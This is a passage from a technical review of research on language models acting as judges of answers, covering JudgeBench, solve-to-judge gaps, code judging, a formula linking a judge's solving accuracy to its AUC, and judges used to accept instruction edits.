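| Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1 / 55.8 | 63.3 / 54.1 | 67.9 / 69.6 | 66.7 / 50.0 | 57.7 / 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 / 49.4 | 42.9 / 42.9 | 37.5 / 64.3 | 64.3 / 26.2 | 40.3 / 47.1 |

The paper must have swapped Llama's solving scores for reasoning and mathematics by mistake. It prints 67.9% for reasoning, but no whole number of correct answers out of 98 reasoning questions gives that percentage, whereas 38 out of 56 mathematics questions does. With the scores corrected, Llama judged only one more mathematics question correctly than it solved.

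The two figures in the last column are within 2 points of each other for three of the four models, and the better solvers are the better judges. Tan and colleagues conclude that judging ability is highly correlated with solving ability. One possible reason is that the judge solves the question and picks the answer that matches its own. But the totals are close partly because large differences in opposite directions cancel out.

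On coding, all four models scored 14 to 38 points higher at solving problems than at judging answers to them. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 64.3% of the problems but scored 26.2% as a judge, about what random guessing would achieve. Tan and colleagues suggest that code is harder to evaluate than to write. A plausible reason is that two correct programs can look very different, so a judge that has written a correct one still can't tell which candidate works by comparing them with its own. It would have to trace each program step by step and find an input on which one of them fails.

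The judges did better than the solvers on mathematics, by margins ranging from 27 points for Gemini down to that single question for Llama. Tan and colleagues think that logical errors in mathematics are easier to spot. A judge also has only two answers to choose between, so even when it can't finish a problem, it might notice that one of them is impossible.

Solving and judging scores can't be compared directly, even when they are equal, because the two tasks have different chance levels. Gemini's scores of 49.4% for judging answers to knowledge questions and 33.1% for solving the questions therefore don't show that it was better at judging.

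JudgeBench includes only questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, so GPT-4o's 54.6% solve rate on them is a poor measure of its general ability. The relationship between solving and judging could be quite different on questions that are easy or far too hard for a model. These results are also averages, so they can't show whether a model misjudges the same questions it fails to solve.

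### When Claude wrote the pairs

To find out how much the selection lowered GPT-4o's score, Tan and colleagues built a second set from answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It has 270 pairs: 154 for knowledge, 51 for reasoning, 34 for mathematics and 31 for coding.

Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o scored highest on Claude's pairs, at 53.9%, though this was below the 56.6% it scored on its own. The different mix of categories explains almost none of Claude's drop. If Claude had kept its earlier score in every category, it would have scored 63.8% on its own pairs.

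Some of the drop comes from harder questions. Claude gave mixed results on only 233 of the 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 347 for GPT-4o, and Tan and colleagues believe that when a stronger model writes the answers, the correct and incorrect ones are harder for every judge to tell apart. GPT-4o's result supports this, because its score fell even when it was no longer judging its own answers. But Claude's score fell by 19.5 points and GPT-4o's by 2.7, so most of Claude's drop probably comes from judging questions that were selected because it had made mistakes on them.

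The likely cause of this result is that Claude, when judging, tends to repeat the error it made in the wrong answer. A preference for its own writing can't explain the result, because Claude wrote both answers in every pair. This matters when a model has to pick the best of its own answers, because the choice only makes a difference on questions where those answers disagree, and those are the questions it judges worst.

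### Scores in 2026

Li and colleagues ran their judges on the original 350 pairs in September 2026. The judges had to choose one answer, with no ties, and give probabilities but no explanation. Most of the reasoning models ran at a low setting. Because Li and colleagues report how often each judge was right in both orders, their results can be set beside the original scores:

| Judge | Right in one order | Right in both orders | Choice changed with order |
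| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1% | 91.7% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.9% | 88.3% | 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 83.7% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 82.6% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0% | 68.3% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.0% | 52.3% | 28.3% |

(The last column counts failed replies as changes.)

The best judges now score 12 points above o3-mini at its high setting, and answer order hardly affects them. Order still matters a great deal for cheaper models. When shown each pair in both orders, GPT-4.1 mini picked whichever answer came first both times on 83 pairs and whichever came second both times on 16.

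Published totals are not always comparable. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reprints GPT-4o's category scores but reports a total of 59.8%, because it weights the four categories equally instead of by their number of pairs. It also lists the scores of an older model, o1-mini, under the name o3-mini.

The gap between knowledge and the other categories has shrunk, though it may not have closed. In 2025, o3-mini at its high setting scored 67.5% on knowledge and 92.9% on reasoning and coding combined, a difference of 25 points. Li and colleagues break down GPT-6 Astra's scores by category, using one answer order and moving MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions into the mathematics category. It scored 90.9% on knowledge, about the same as its 91.0% on mathematics, but 95.9% on logic puzzles and 97.6% on coding. Its knowledge score is about 5 points below its score on reasoning and coding combined, with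 a standard error of about 3 points, so the remaining gap could be due to chance.

Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of the remaining errors. GPT-6 Astra's choice differed from the key on 24 pairs. Members of the research team reviewed all 24 without seeing the key or the judges' choices. They agreed with the key on five pairs and with GPT-6 Astra on two, and couldn't decide on the other 17. In at least six of those 17, both answers seemed acceptable. The benchmark can therefore hardly distinguish between judges that score much above 93%.

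The large rise in the knowledge score is harder to explain. Newer models may know more. They may also have seen the questions, because MMLU-Pro and JudgeBench have both been public since 2024. Li and colleagues say they can't rule this out for JEV, and the same doubt applies to any recent model. The category also tests more than memory. Its 14 subjects include physics and chemistry, and the parachutist question depends more on a formula and some calculus than on a remembered fact. A high score therefore doesn't show that a judge can check facts that can't be derived by reasoning.

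All of these judges are also much stronger than the model whose mistakes they judge. On the pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-6 Astra scored about 95% when tested with the answers in one order, while the best judge in the original study scored 53.9% when tested in both orders. None of these studies built pairs from GPT-6 Astra's own correct and incorrect answers, and Claude's results suggest that GPT-6 Astra would do worse on such pairs.

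GPT-6 Astra's accuracy is less even on other pairs. Li and colleagues tested it on PPE, a benchmark that also pairs a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, such as Llama 3 8B or Claude 3 Haiku. On sets of 80 pairs, again shown in only one order, it scored 96.2% on mathematics from the MATH benchmark, 91.2% on graduate-level science, 88.8% on MMLU-Pro and 78.8% on MBPP-Plus, a set of short Python exercises. Coding was its best category on JudgeBench and its worst on PPE, so a high score on contest problems does not reliably predict how well it will judge other code.

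## Solving and judging the same mathematics and code questions

A model that solves 60% of a set of questions and judges 65% of them correctly may be misjudging the questions it can't solve, or many that it can. Averages like JudgeBench's can't separate the two cases, so Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, recorded for each question whether the model solved it and whether it judged it correctly.

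They took pairs of correct and incorrect answers from PPE, the benchmark that Li and colleagues also used. The questions came from three sets: MATH (competition problems), MMLU-Pro, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The twelve judges were open models with 7 or 32 billion parameters, eight of which had special training as judges. Each model answered the questions itself, judged the pairs without help, and judged them again with the true answer in the prompt. These are the averages over the three sets for five of the models:

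| Judge | Questions solved | Pairs judged correctly | Solved questions it misjudged | Pairs judged correctly with the true answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% | 60.0% | 37.3% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5% | 66.7% | 29.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 69.6% | 64.2% | 30.2% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.5% | 79.4% | 16.0% | 94.4% |
| RM-R1 (32B, trained as a judge) | 80.8% | 81.6% | 13.9% | 96.5% |

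Models that were better at solving the questions were usually better at judging them too. One exception was the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which scored 5 points higher than Qwen2.5-32B at solving but 2.5 points lower at judging pairs.

Every judge improved when the prompt included the true answer. Sun and colleagues describe the judges as converging on 95%, which fits the six larger models (92.6% to 96.5%), but the six smaller ones reached only 82.6% to 91.5%. A small judge can therefore still make mistakes when it is given the answer and only has to identify which of two long solutions agrees with it.

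### Questions a model solves but misjudges

The fourth column of the table shows the solve-to-judge gap, the share of a model's correctly solved questions that it misjudges. Sun and colleagues give its range as 14% to 37% in their abstract, 14.9% to 35.2% beside their main chart, and 13.9% to 37.3% in their detailed results. A judge that tossed a coin would misjudge half of these questions, so a gap of 37% is not far from guessing.

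In one of their examples, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the question asks for the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on the graph of y = f(x). Substituting gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2 and the point (8, 2) gives a sum of 10. Qwen2.5-7B got 10 when it answered the question alone. As a judge, it compared a solution that reached 10 with one that halved the original x-coordinate and arrived at (2, 2), with a sum of 4. It rejected the correct solution and praised the other for "appropriately adjusting the coordinates".

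Sun and colleagues conclude that models solve problems less well when they are judging, but the instructions may be partly responsible. The prompt for Qwen2.5-7B asked it to begin by comparing the two answers and to consider qualities such as helpfulness and creativity. It didn't ask the model to solve the problem first, an instruction that more than halved GPT-4's failures in the MT-Bench experiments.

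Lucky guesses also inflate the gap. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing at random gets about 25% right, and Qwen2.5-7B got 32%. If it could solve some questions and guessed the rest at random, it could solve only about 9%, and roughly seven in ten of its correct answers were guesses. Its gap of 44.5% on GPQA is therefore weak evidence that it misjudged questions it could solve. MATH is a better test because its answers can rarely be guessed. The gap persists there but is much smaller for the stronger judges, ranging from 4.7% for the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 to 33.7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

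### Splitting judging accuracy into two parts

If $s$ is the share of questions a model solves, $a$ its judging accuracy on those questions and $b$ its judging accuracy on the rest, then its overall judging accuracy is

$$J = s\,a + (1-s)\,b.$$

Suppose a model solves 60% of the questions, judges 75% of those correctly, and guesses on the rest, getting half of them right. Its judging accuracy is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 65%. That is close to its solving accuracy of 60%, even though out of every 100 questions it misjudges 15 that it solved and correctly judges 20 that it didn't.

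The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much different changes would improve this judge. If the judge solved 70% of the questions instead of 60%, with everything else unchanged, its judging accuracy would rise by only 2.5 points. Halving the solve-to-judge gap, from 25% to 12.5%, would raise it by 7.5 points.

Sun and colleagues report $s$, $J$ and the gap for each set of questions, so the formula can be solved for $b$, the accuracy on questions the judge failed to solve. Averaged over the twelve judges, the results are:

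| Question set | Accuracy on solved questions | Accuracy on unsolved questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 83% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro | 75% | 57% |
| GPQA | 63% | 46% |

On MATH, the judges did much better than guessing on problems they had failed to solve. Qwen2.5-7B was about as accurate on these problems (68%) as on those it had solved (66%). Judges may notice a faulty step without being able to finish the problem, as Tan and colleagues suggested for the mathematics pairs in JudgeBench. They may also solve the problem on the second attempt, since a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Some of these figures are based on few questions, because the best solvers failed on less than a tenth of MATH.

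On GPQA, judges did no better than chance on questions they couldn't solve, and some scored well below 50%. Judges making the same errors as the answers they judge would have this effect, and replies without a readable verdict could also lower the score.

### Rewarding the solution as well as the verdict

To narrow the gap, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve each question before judging it. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and training favours those with a higher reward. A response earned half a point if its verdict was right and half if its own solution was right. For questions with a known answer, a simple program checked the solution. For questions of taste, a separate reward model scored the model's own answer and both candidates. The model earned the second half-point if its answer's score was closer to the better candidate's score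 than to the other's. The training set had 20,000 pairs.

Training cut the average gap from 37.3% to 21.1%. Accuracy on all of PPE's correctness questions, which also cover code and instruction following, rose from 56.7% to 65.5%. The formula predicts about this much improvement, since a 16-point gain on the half of the questions that the model could solve adds about 8 points overall. The average over four benchmarks, including two that test human preferences among other things, rose from 66.9% to 72.7%.

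The rewards for the solution and the verdict both mattered. Rewarding only the verdict narrowed the gap only to 30.4%, while rewarding only the solution widened it to 44.5% and lowered accuracy on the correctness questions to 53.4%. Practice at solving problems while judging was therefore not enough, and the model also had to learn to base its verdict on its solution.

### Earlier tests on mathematics and logic

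Two studies from 2024 show how weak judges were on such questions before reasoning models became common. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested eight open models as judges of paired answers to mathematics problems, which ranged from grade-school word problems to the MATH benchmark. Unlike in JudgeBench, a pair could contain two correct answers or two wrong ones, and the judge had to say which case applied.

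The four best judges were right more than 95% of the time when both answers were correct. When exactly one was correct, no judge exceeded 79.6% on any set of problems. The judges did worst when both answers were wrong. A lenient judge would produce this pattern, because a tendency to call answers correct helps when both are correct and hurts otherwise.

The judges also tended to favour answers from the stronger of the two models. Their accuracy sometimes approached 100% when only the stronger model was right, but was often below 20% when only the weaker one was. Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more convincingly, and they could predict between 69% and 76% of the verdicts from word choice or grammatical patterns alone. But those patterns also help identify which model wrote an answer, and therefore which answer is likely to be correct, so they would partly predict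 the verdicts of even a judge that checked the mathematics carefully. Another possible explanation is that the judges make the same errors as the stronger model. Questions that a strong model gets wrong and a weak one gets right are unusual, and they may contain traps that also mislead the judge.

Judging between two candidate answers was a poor use of a capable model. Letting Llama 3.1 70B pick the answer improved accuracy over the better candidate model by an average of only 0.3 percentage points. For all four large judges, having the judge solve the problem itself and taking a majority vote over its answer and the two candidates was at least as accurate on average as having it pick. These judges were much better at ranking models, and each chose the stronger model's answers more often in every pairing.

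The other study is part of White, Dooley and colleagues (2024), in *LiveBench*, which introduced the benchmark that later supplied JudgeBench's logic and mathematics questions. GPT-4 Turbo marked single answers as correct or incorrect, some its own and some by Claude 3 Opus. The questions came from three school competitions (the American AMC and AIME, and the British SMC) and from zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who has which job, hobby or nationality. The last column below gives the error rate of a marker that gives every answer the same mark, whichever mark is more often right:

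| Questions | Answers by | Actually correct | GPT-4 Turbo's error rate | Same mark every time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMC | GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 38.0% | 46% |
| AMC | Claude 3 Opus | 56% | 38.8% | 44% |
| AIME | GPT-4 Turbo | 13.8% | 21.4% | 13.8% |
| AIME | Claude 3 Opus | 6.9% | 10.3% | 6.9% |
| SMC | GPT-4 Turbo | 70.6% | 35.3% | 29.4% |
| SMC | Claude 3 Opus | 58.8% | 29.4% | 41.2% |
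| Zebra puzzles | GPT-4 Turbo | 38% | 42.0% | 38% |
| Zebra puzzles | Claude 3 Opus | 34% | 46.0% | 34% |

The judging error rates on AIME are low only because nearly all the answers were wrong. In five of the eight rows, GPT-4 Turbo made more mistakes than a marker that gave every answer the same verdict without reading it.

When a model marks its own answers, the correct answers are the questions it solved, so these results also show the solve-to-judge gap. GPT-4 Turbo solved 38% of the zebra puzzles but marked 68% of its answers correct, and 42% of its judgments were wrong. These figures imply that, for every 100 puzzles, it accepted 36 wrong answers and rejected six correct ones. Most of its errors were therefore on puzzles it couldn't solve. It misjudged 58% of those, compared with 16% of the puzzles it had solved. White and colleagues call the test preliminary, and it included only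 17 SMC questions.

### Judging code without running it

In JudgeBench, the models were worse at judging code than at writing it, probably because a correct program can look different from the judge's own. To check whether a list contains duplicates, for example, one program might sort the list and compare neighbours, while another records every item it has seen. A judge that wrote the first program still has to work out whether the second handles every input, including edge cases such as an empty list. It may also have to estimate running time, because programming contests reject programs that are too slow.

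*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested code judging on a larger scale, with 5,352 pairs built from contest problems. The judge chooses between two programs in 2,103 pairs, two repairs of a faulty program in 2,409, and two unit tests in 840. Each unit test gives an input and the output that a correct program should produce. Running the programs against known tests showed which were correct, but the judges couldn't run anything. They saw each pair in both orders, and the score is the average accuracy, so guessing gives 50%.

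Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 82.1%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 79.9%. Judges without extended reasoning all scored below 60%, including 70-billion-parameter models with special training as judges. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller reasoning model, scored 65.6%. Swapping the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points, though Gemini 2.5 Pro's changed least. (The benchmark also labels pairs as easy, medium or hard, but by how many of the top judges got them right, so low scores on the hard pairs are built in.)

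The results depended on which model wrote the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct program 90.5% of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the programs, but 72.9% when it had written them itself. Shared errors could explain some of that difference, but other judges showed it too. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 87.4% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs and 69.0% on Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A simpler explanation is that models that are better at coding make subtler mistakes. Jiang and colleagues note that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost perfect on JudgeBench, where GPT-4o had written the code.

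The unit tests were the hardest category for most judges. Each test has a single correct output, but this is of little use to a judge that can't calculate it reliably. The judge has to work through the whole calculation by hand for one particular input. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 79.5% of these pairs correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 53.2%.

Scoring programs one at a time from 1 to 5 often produced ties. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, gave both programs the same score in 47% of pairs. It scored the correct one higher in 46% and the wrong one higher in 7%. When the scores differed, the correct program usually had the higher one, so this method could suit a developer who can leave some cases undecided.

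Choosing among several programs is harder than choosing between two. Jiang and colleagues sampled five programs per problem and counted a success only when a correct program beat every incorrect one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, the success rate was 81.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs and 42.5% for Gemini's own.

Other studies of code found judges too willing to accept faulty programs. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 Turbo was the best judge tested but still often misjudged whether code was correct. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that smaller and open models often pass incorrect code, and that verdicts depend on the prompt and the format of the task. Most of the judges in these studies are older models, but even GPT-6 Astra had trouble with PPE's short Python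 exercises.

### What running the program adds

Running a program shows what the code does, so the judge doesn't have to predict it. In an experiment in *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a model revises its program either with no feedback or with a one-line report from an online judge, which here is ordinary software that runs the program on a series of test cases. The report might be that the program gave a wrong answer on the first test, or that it exceeded the time limit on the sixth and scored 25 out of 100. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) instead asks a model whether its own program is correct and allows only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. The study uses the model's confidence in that word as a baseline for other ways of predicting correctness, and runs the programs only to check the predictions.

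A judge that can run code still needs correct answers, because a test is useful only if its expected output is right. If nobody has supplied tests, the judge has to write them, and CodeJudgeBench shows that judges can be unreliable at telling correct tests from wrong ones. Running two candidate programs on the same input partly avoids this problem. If each input has only one correct output and the programs' outputs differ, at least one program is wrong, and the judge only needs to find the correct output for that input. If the outputs match on every input tried, both programs may still contain the same bug. Even a full set of tests can miss an error, so "correct" in these benchmarks means only that a program passed the tests it was given.

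### Does worked reasoning expose errors or hide them?

A judge that can't solve a problem may still be able to follow someone else's working and find a mistake in it. But the working might also persuade the judge to accept a wrong answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects. (This Zhu is not the author of the study of short science answers.) Three small commercial models and 19 undergraduates decided whether answers to 40 competition-style mathematics problems were correct. They saw some answers alone and others with the working.

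| Raters | Answer only | Answer and working |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models, replying at once | 55.0% | 84.8% |
| Models, reasoning briefly first | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| Students | 83.6% | 80.9% |

The jump from 55.0% to 84.8% overstates the benefit of seeing the working, because Zhu and colleagues chose the 40 problems so that models replying at once, with only the answer to go on, were right on half of them. This fixed the starting point near 50%. When the models could reason first, seeing the working added about 6 points. The students' small drop, about four verdicts out of 152, could easily be due to chance. For these models, the working helped overall, and it helped most when they hadn't done any of their own.

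The benefit shrank after the model writing the working was trained on preferences between pairs of responses. Zhu and colleagues followed Tulu 3.1 8B, an open model, through its training. They looked at grade-school problems where the raters had accepted a wrong answer when they saw only the answer. After Tulu had been trained to imitate good responses, the raters caught 71.7% of these errors when they saw its working. After the next stage, preference training, they caught 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this stage made all of Tulu's explanations more fluent, including the wrong ones.

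The study found a similar pattern across seven models. The more accurate models tended to show working that was less useful for checking their answers, mainly because raters missed more of their errors. Persuasive writing may not be the whole reason, because a stronger model makes its mistakes on harder problems, where errors are difficult to find however the model explains itself.

In CodeJudgeBench, showing judges the full response, including the explanation around the code, raised their average accuracy by only about one percentage point over showing them the code alone. It lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge, from 82.0% to 80.6%.

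In Zhu and colleagues' study, new information helped the raters, but changing the style of the working or adding statements of confidence didn't. For mathematics, the team rewrote each solution after comparing it with the same model's other attempts at the problem, which revealed inconsistencies. For factual questions, where further attempts may repeat the same false belief, they added the results of an outside fact-check.

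## A model of the judge as a hidden solver, and its test on three kinds of question

Sun and colleagues' results show that judges usually do better on questions they can solve, but not how much solving ability a judge needs before its verdicts carry any information. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed a formula for that minimum. They treat a judge without an answer key as a hidden solver, which privately works out its own answer and accepts a candidate answer only if the two match.

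The formula uses the judge's solving accuracy, $c$, and the number of possible answers, $k$. It assumes that the candidate answer doesn't influence the judge's own answer, and that when the judge makes a mistake, it is equally likely to reach any of the $k-1$ wrong answers.

The judge then accepts a correct candidate whenever it solves the question, which has probability $c$. It accepts a wrong candidate only if it makes a mistake, with probability $1-c$, and lands on that same wrong answer, with probability $1/(k-1)$. If a judge accepts a share $t$ of correct answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, its AUC is $(1+t-f)/2$, because it ranks a pair correctly when it accepts only the correct answer and gets half credit when it treats both alike. Here $t$ is $c$ and $f$ is $(1-c)/(k-1)$. The difference $t-f$ simplifies to $(ck-1)/(k-1)$, so

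$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{ck-1}{2(k-1)}.$$

Suppose a judge solves 26.7% of a set of five-option questions. It accepts 26.7% of the correct answers and 0.733 / 4 = 18.3% of the wrong ones, so its AUC is 0.542, barely better than chance.

The AUC is above 0.5 only if $c$ is greater than $1/k$. A judge that solves exactly one in five of these questions accepts 20% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts don't help distinguish between them.

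When answers are free text, $k$ is very large and two wrong answers rarely match. The judge then accepts almost no wrong answers, and the formula approaches $(1+c)/2$. A judge that solves 60% of the questions would have an AUC of 0.80 on free-text questions and 0.73 on four-option ones.

Chen and colleagues treat these values as upper limits because random variation in a judge's scores pulls its AUC towards 0.5, and shared errors lower it further.

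### When the judge makes the same mistakes

Real mistakes are not spread evenly. Multiple-choice questions often include a tempting wrong option, and models trained on similar text tend to choose the same one. If $r$ is the chance that the judge would give the same wrong answer as the candidate, then

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + c - r}{2}.$$

For the judge that solves 60% of four-option questions, evenly spread errors give an $r$ of 13.3% and an AUC of 0.73. If $r$ rises to 30%, the AUC falls to 0.65. If every error is shared, $r$ equals $1-c$, and the AUC becomes $(1 + c - (1-c))/2 = c$, or 0.60. Whenever $r$ is as large as $c$, the judge does no better than chance, even if it solves far more than $1/k$ of the questions, so passing that threshold is necessary but not sufficient for beating chance.

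Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a leaderboard of four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. If the judge in the example shared errors at the 60% rate, it would have an $r$ of 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% and an AUC of 0.68. The true AUC could be lower, because questions that one model gets wrong tend to be hard for the judge too.

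Kim and colleagues also implemented the hidden solver literally, using one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated stronger models, because it couldn't credit a correct answer to a question it had got wrong. The overrating was worst for models from the judge's own company, a pattern that is easy to mistake for self-preference. Using more judges helps less than it might seem to, since Hossain and colleagues estimate that their ten judges provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

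Shared errors could partly explain why judging and solving totals are so close in JudgeBench, although Chen and colleagues don't make this connection. The wrong answer in each pair came from a capable model, so it is often a mistake the judge might make too. If the judge's own wrong answers always matched the ones in the pairs, it would pick the correct answer on exactly the questions it could solve, and its judging score would equal its solving accuracy.

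But Tan and colleagues didn't score JudgeBench by AUC. When a judge's own answer matches neither candidate, AUC gives the judge half credit. Their two-order scoring gives no credit if the judge declares a tie both times, and a quarter on average if it picks a candidate at random each time. A hidden solver could therefore score close to its solving accuracy without sharing any errors, so we can't tell from the totals which explanation is right.

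### Keeping easy and hard questions apart

Mixing easy and hard questions can greatly inflate a judge's AUC. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each, and gets the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. The judge ignores what the answers say, and gives every answer to the easy question a high score and every answer to the hard one a low score.

There are 100 ways to pair one of the ten correct answers with one of the ten wrong ones. In 81 of them, the correct answer belongs to the easy question and the wrong one to the hard question, so the judge ranks them correctly. It ties on 18 pairs and gets one wrong, which gives an AUC of 0.90. If we only pair answers to the same question, all 18 pairs are ties and the AUC is 0.5.

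Pooling also inflates the AUC of a judge that does try to solve the questions. If the answers were free text and a hidden solver solved the easy question 90% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time, its within-question AUC would average 0.75, but its pooled AUC would be 0.91.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found a gap of this kind in real data when predicting from a model's internal signals, early in an attempt, whether it would solve a mathematics problem. After four tokens, the predictions had a pooled AUC of 0.849, but an AUC of 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. They reflected which problems were easy and nothing detectable about how the attempt was going. Bulut also points out that a dataset with one answer per question contains no pairs of answers to the same question, so even a very high AUC on it could come from difficulty alone.

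### Research mathematics, factual questions and graduate science

Chen and colleagues tested their formula on a system, described in *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), that improves a language model by rewriting its instructions. The model stays fixed, and a second model reads records of its successes and failures and proposes edits to a short "skill document" that guides it. The system keeps an edit only if it raises the score on a separate set of questions with known answers, a step called the gate. If a judge could replace the known answers, the method would also work on tasks that have no answer key.

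In the first experiment, the judge scored every answer, but its scores did not affect which edits the system kept. If they had, they would have changed which answers the judge saw next, and the system might have drifted towards wrong answers that the judge scored highly. Claude Haiku wrote the answers, and Claude Sonnet judged them. The team also tried Haiku as a judge. The answers comprised 210 to five-option questions in research mathematics, 360 free-text answers to factual questions, and 198 to four-option questions from GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the graduate science questions that Sun and colleagues used. The judges also answered the questions themselves, and an attempt that reached its length limit before giving an answer counted as a failure.

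| Questions | Judge | Solved by the judge | Ceiling from the formula | Pooled AUC | Within-question AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research mathematics | Sonnet | 26.7% | 0.542 | 0.457 | 0.489 |
| Factual | Sonnet | 56.7% | 0.783 | 0.855 | 0.735 |
| Factual | Haiku | 63.3% | 0.817 | not given | 0.634 |
| GPQA | Sonnet | 62.6% | 0.751 | 0.735 | none |
| GPQA | Haiku | 54.0% | 0.694 | 0.794 | none |

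Sonnet couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones in research mathematics, but did moderately well on factual questions. Pooling answers across questions would have overstated its ability on the factual questions by 0.12. GPQA had only one answer per question, so Sonnet's score of 0.735 there is pooled and probably too high. It matches the factual score by coincidence, and the two are not comparable.

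Mathematics was one of the judges' better subjects in JudgeBench and in Sun and colleagues' experiments, but here it was the only one they failed. The difference is that Sonnet could solve far fewer of these problems, only slightly more than the 20% it would get right by guessing. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge is reliable on mathematics or unreliable on factual subjects. Its reliability depends on whether it can answer questions of that difficulty itself.

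Haiku solved slightly more of the factual questions than Sonnet but was worse at judging the answers. Its AUC of 0.634 is almost identical to its solving accuracy of 63.3%, which is what the formula gives when every error is shared. Shared errors are plausible because Haiku was judging answers Haiku had written, but noisy scores could also have lowered its AUC.

All three within-question AUCs are below their ceilings, but two pooled AUCs are above theirs. For Sonnet on factual questions, the excess disappears when only answers to the same question are compared. For Haiku on GPQA, there is no within-question figure to check, and Chen and colleagues count the Haiku result as the only violation of their formula. They suggest that differences in difficulty between questions may have inflated the pooled AUC, and that reading the candidate answer may have helped Haiku solve questions it couldn't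 solve alone. They say that an accuracy of 66% while grading would explain the result, but by their formula it would have to be 69%.

These are small samples, and answers to the same question are not independent, so the results are less certain than the number of answers suggests. To see whether the pattern holds more widely, the team tested four open models from three developers. On research mathematics, these judges solved between 8% and 21% of the questions, and their AUCs ranged from 0.31 to 0.57. On factual questions they solved between 33% and 80%, with AUCs from 0.67 to 0.80. DeepSeek-V4-flash had an AUC of 0.76 on GPQA, where it solved 73% of the questions, and 0.31 on mathematics, where it solved 8%. (It ran out of room on 75% of the mathematics questions, so 8% may understate its ability.)

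All twelve AUCs are pooled, and they fit the formula only loosely. MiMo-7B solved 42% of the GPQA questions, well above the 25% threshold, yet its AUC was 0.47. This is possible if it made many of the same errors as Haiku. Four of the twelve AUCs are above the ceiling that the formula gives for that judge. Differences in difficulty could explain the two on factual questions. They are less likely to explain MiMo-7B's AUC of 0.57 on mathematics, where its ceiling is 0.44, because pooling didn't raise Sonnet's AUC on those questions. Counting unfinished attempts as failures may have made the ceiling too low.

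Published benchmark scores can make a judge look much better than it is. Sonnet scored 84.0% on GPQA when the team left out attempts that never reached an answer, and 62.6% when the team counted them as failures. It scored lower, at 54.7%, on similar but less widely circulated questions, possibly because it had seen some of the GPQA questions in training. With the 84.0% figure, the formula would give a ceiling of 0.89 instead of 0.75.

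### When judges controlled the changes

Chen and colleagues then let judges decide which edits to keep. They compared this with using the known answers to decide and with deciding at random. The final scores below come from questions with known answers and are averaged over three runs for factual questions and two for mathematics.

| Questions | Gate | Judge's within-question AUC | Final score | Harmful edits accepted | Helpful edits rejected |
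| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual | Known answers | – | 0.908 | 0% | 0% |
| Factual | Better judge | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0% | 44% |
| Factual | Worse judge | 0.620 | 0.842 | 33% | 33% |
| Factual | Random | – | 0.875 | 33% | 50% |
| Mathematics | Known answers | – | 0.363 | 0% | 0% |
| Mathematics | Judge | 0.425 | 0.238 | 50% | 50% |
| Mathematics | Random | – | 0.350 | 25% | 25% |

The judge with the higher AUC never accepted a harmful edit, while the other accepted a third of them. But the first judge also rejected many helpful edits, and both judges' final scores were lower than the random gate's. The higher AUC was thus associated with safer decisions but not with a better result. On mathematics, the judge did worse than the random gate in both runs.

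These differences are tentative because each gate had only two or three runs. Yang, Gong and colleagues report that their finished skill documents contained only one to four accepted edits, so the error rates probably depend on a few decisions. On mathematics, even the gate with the known answers barely beat the random one, which suggests that a good judge could have improved the results only slightly.

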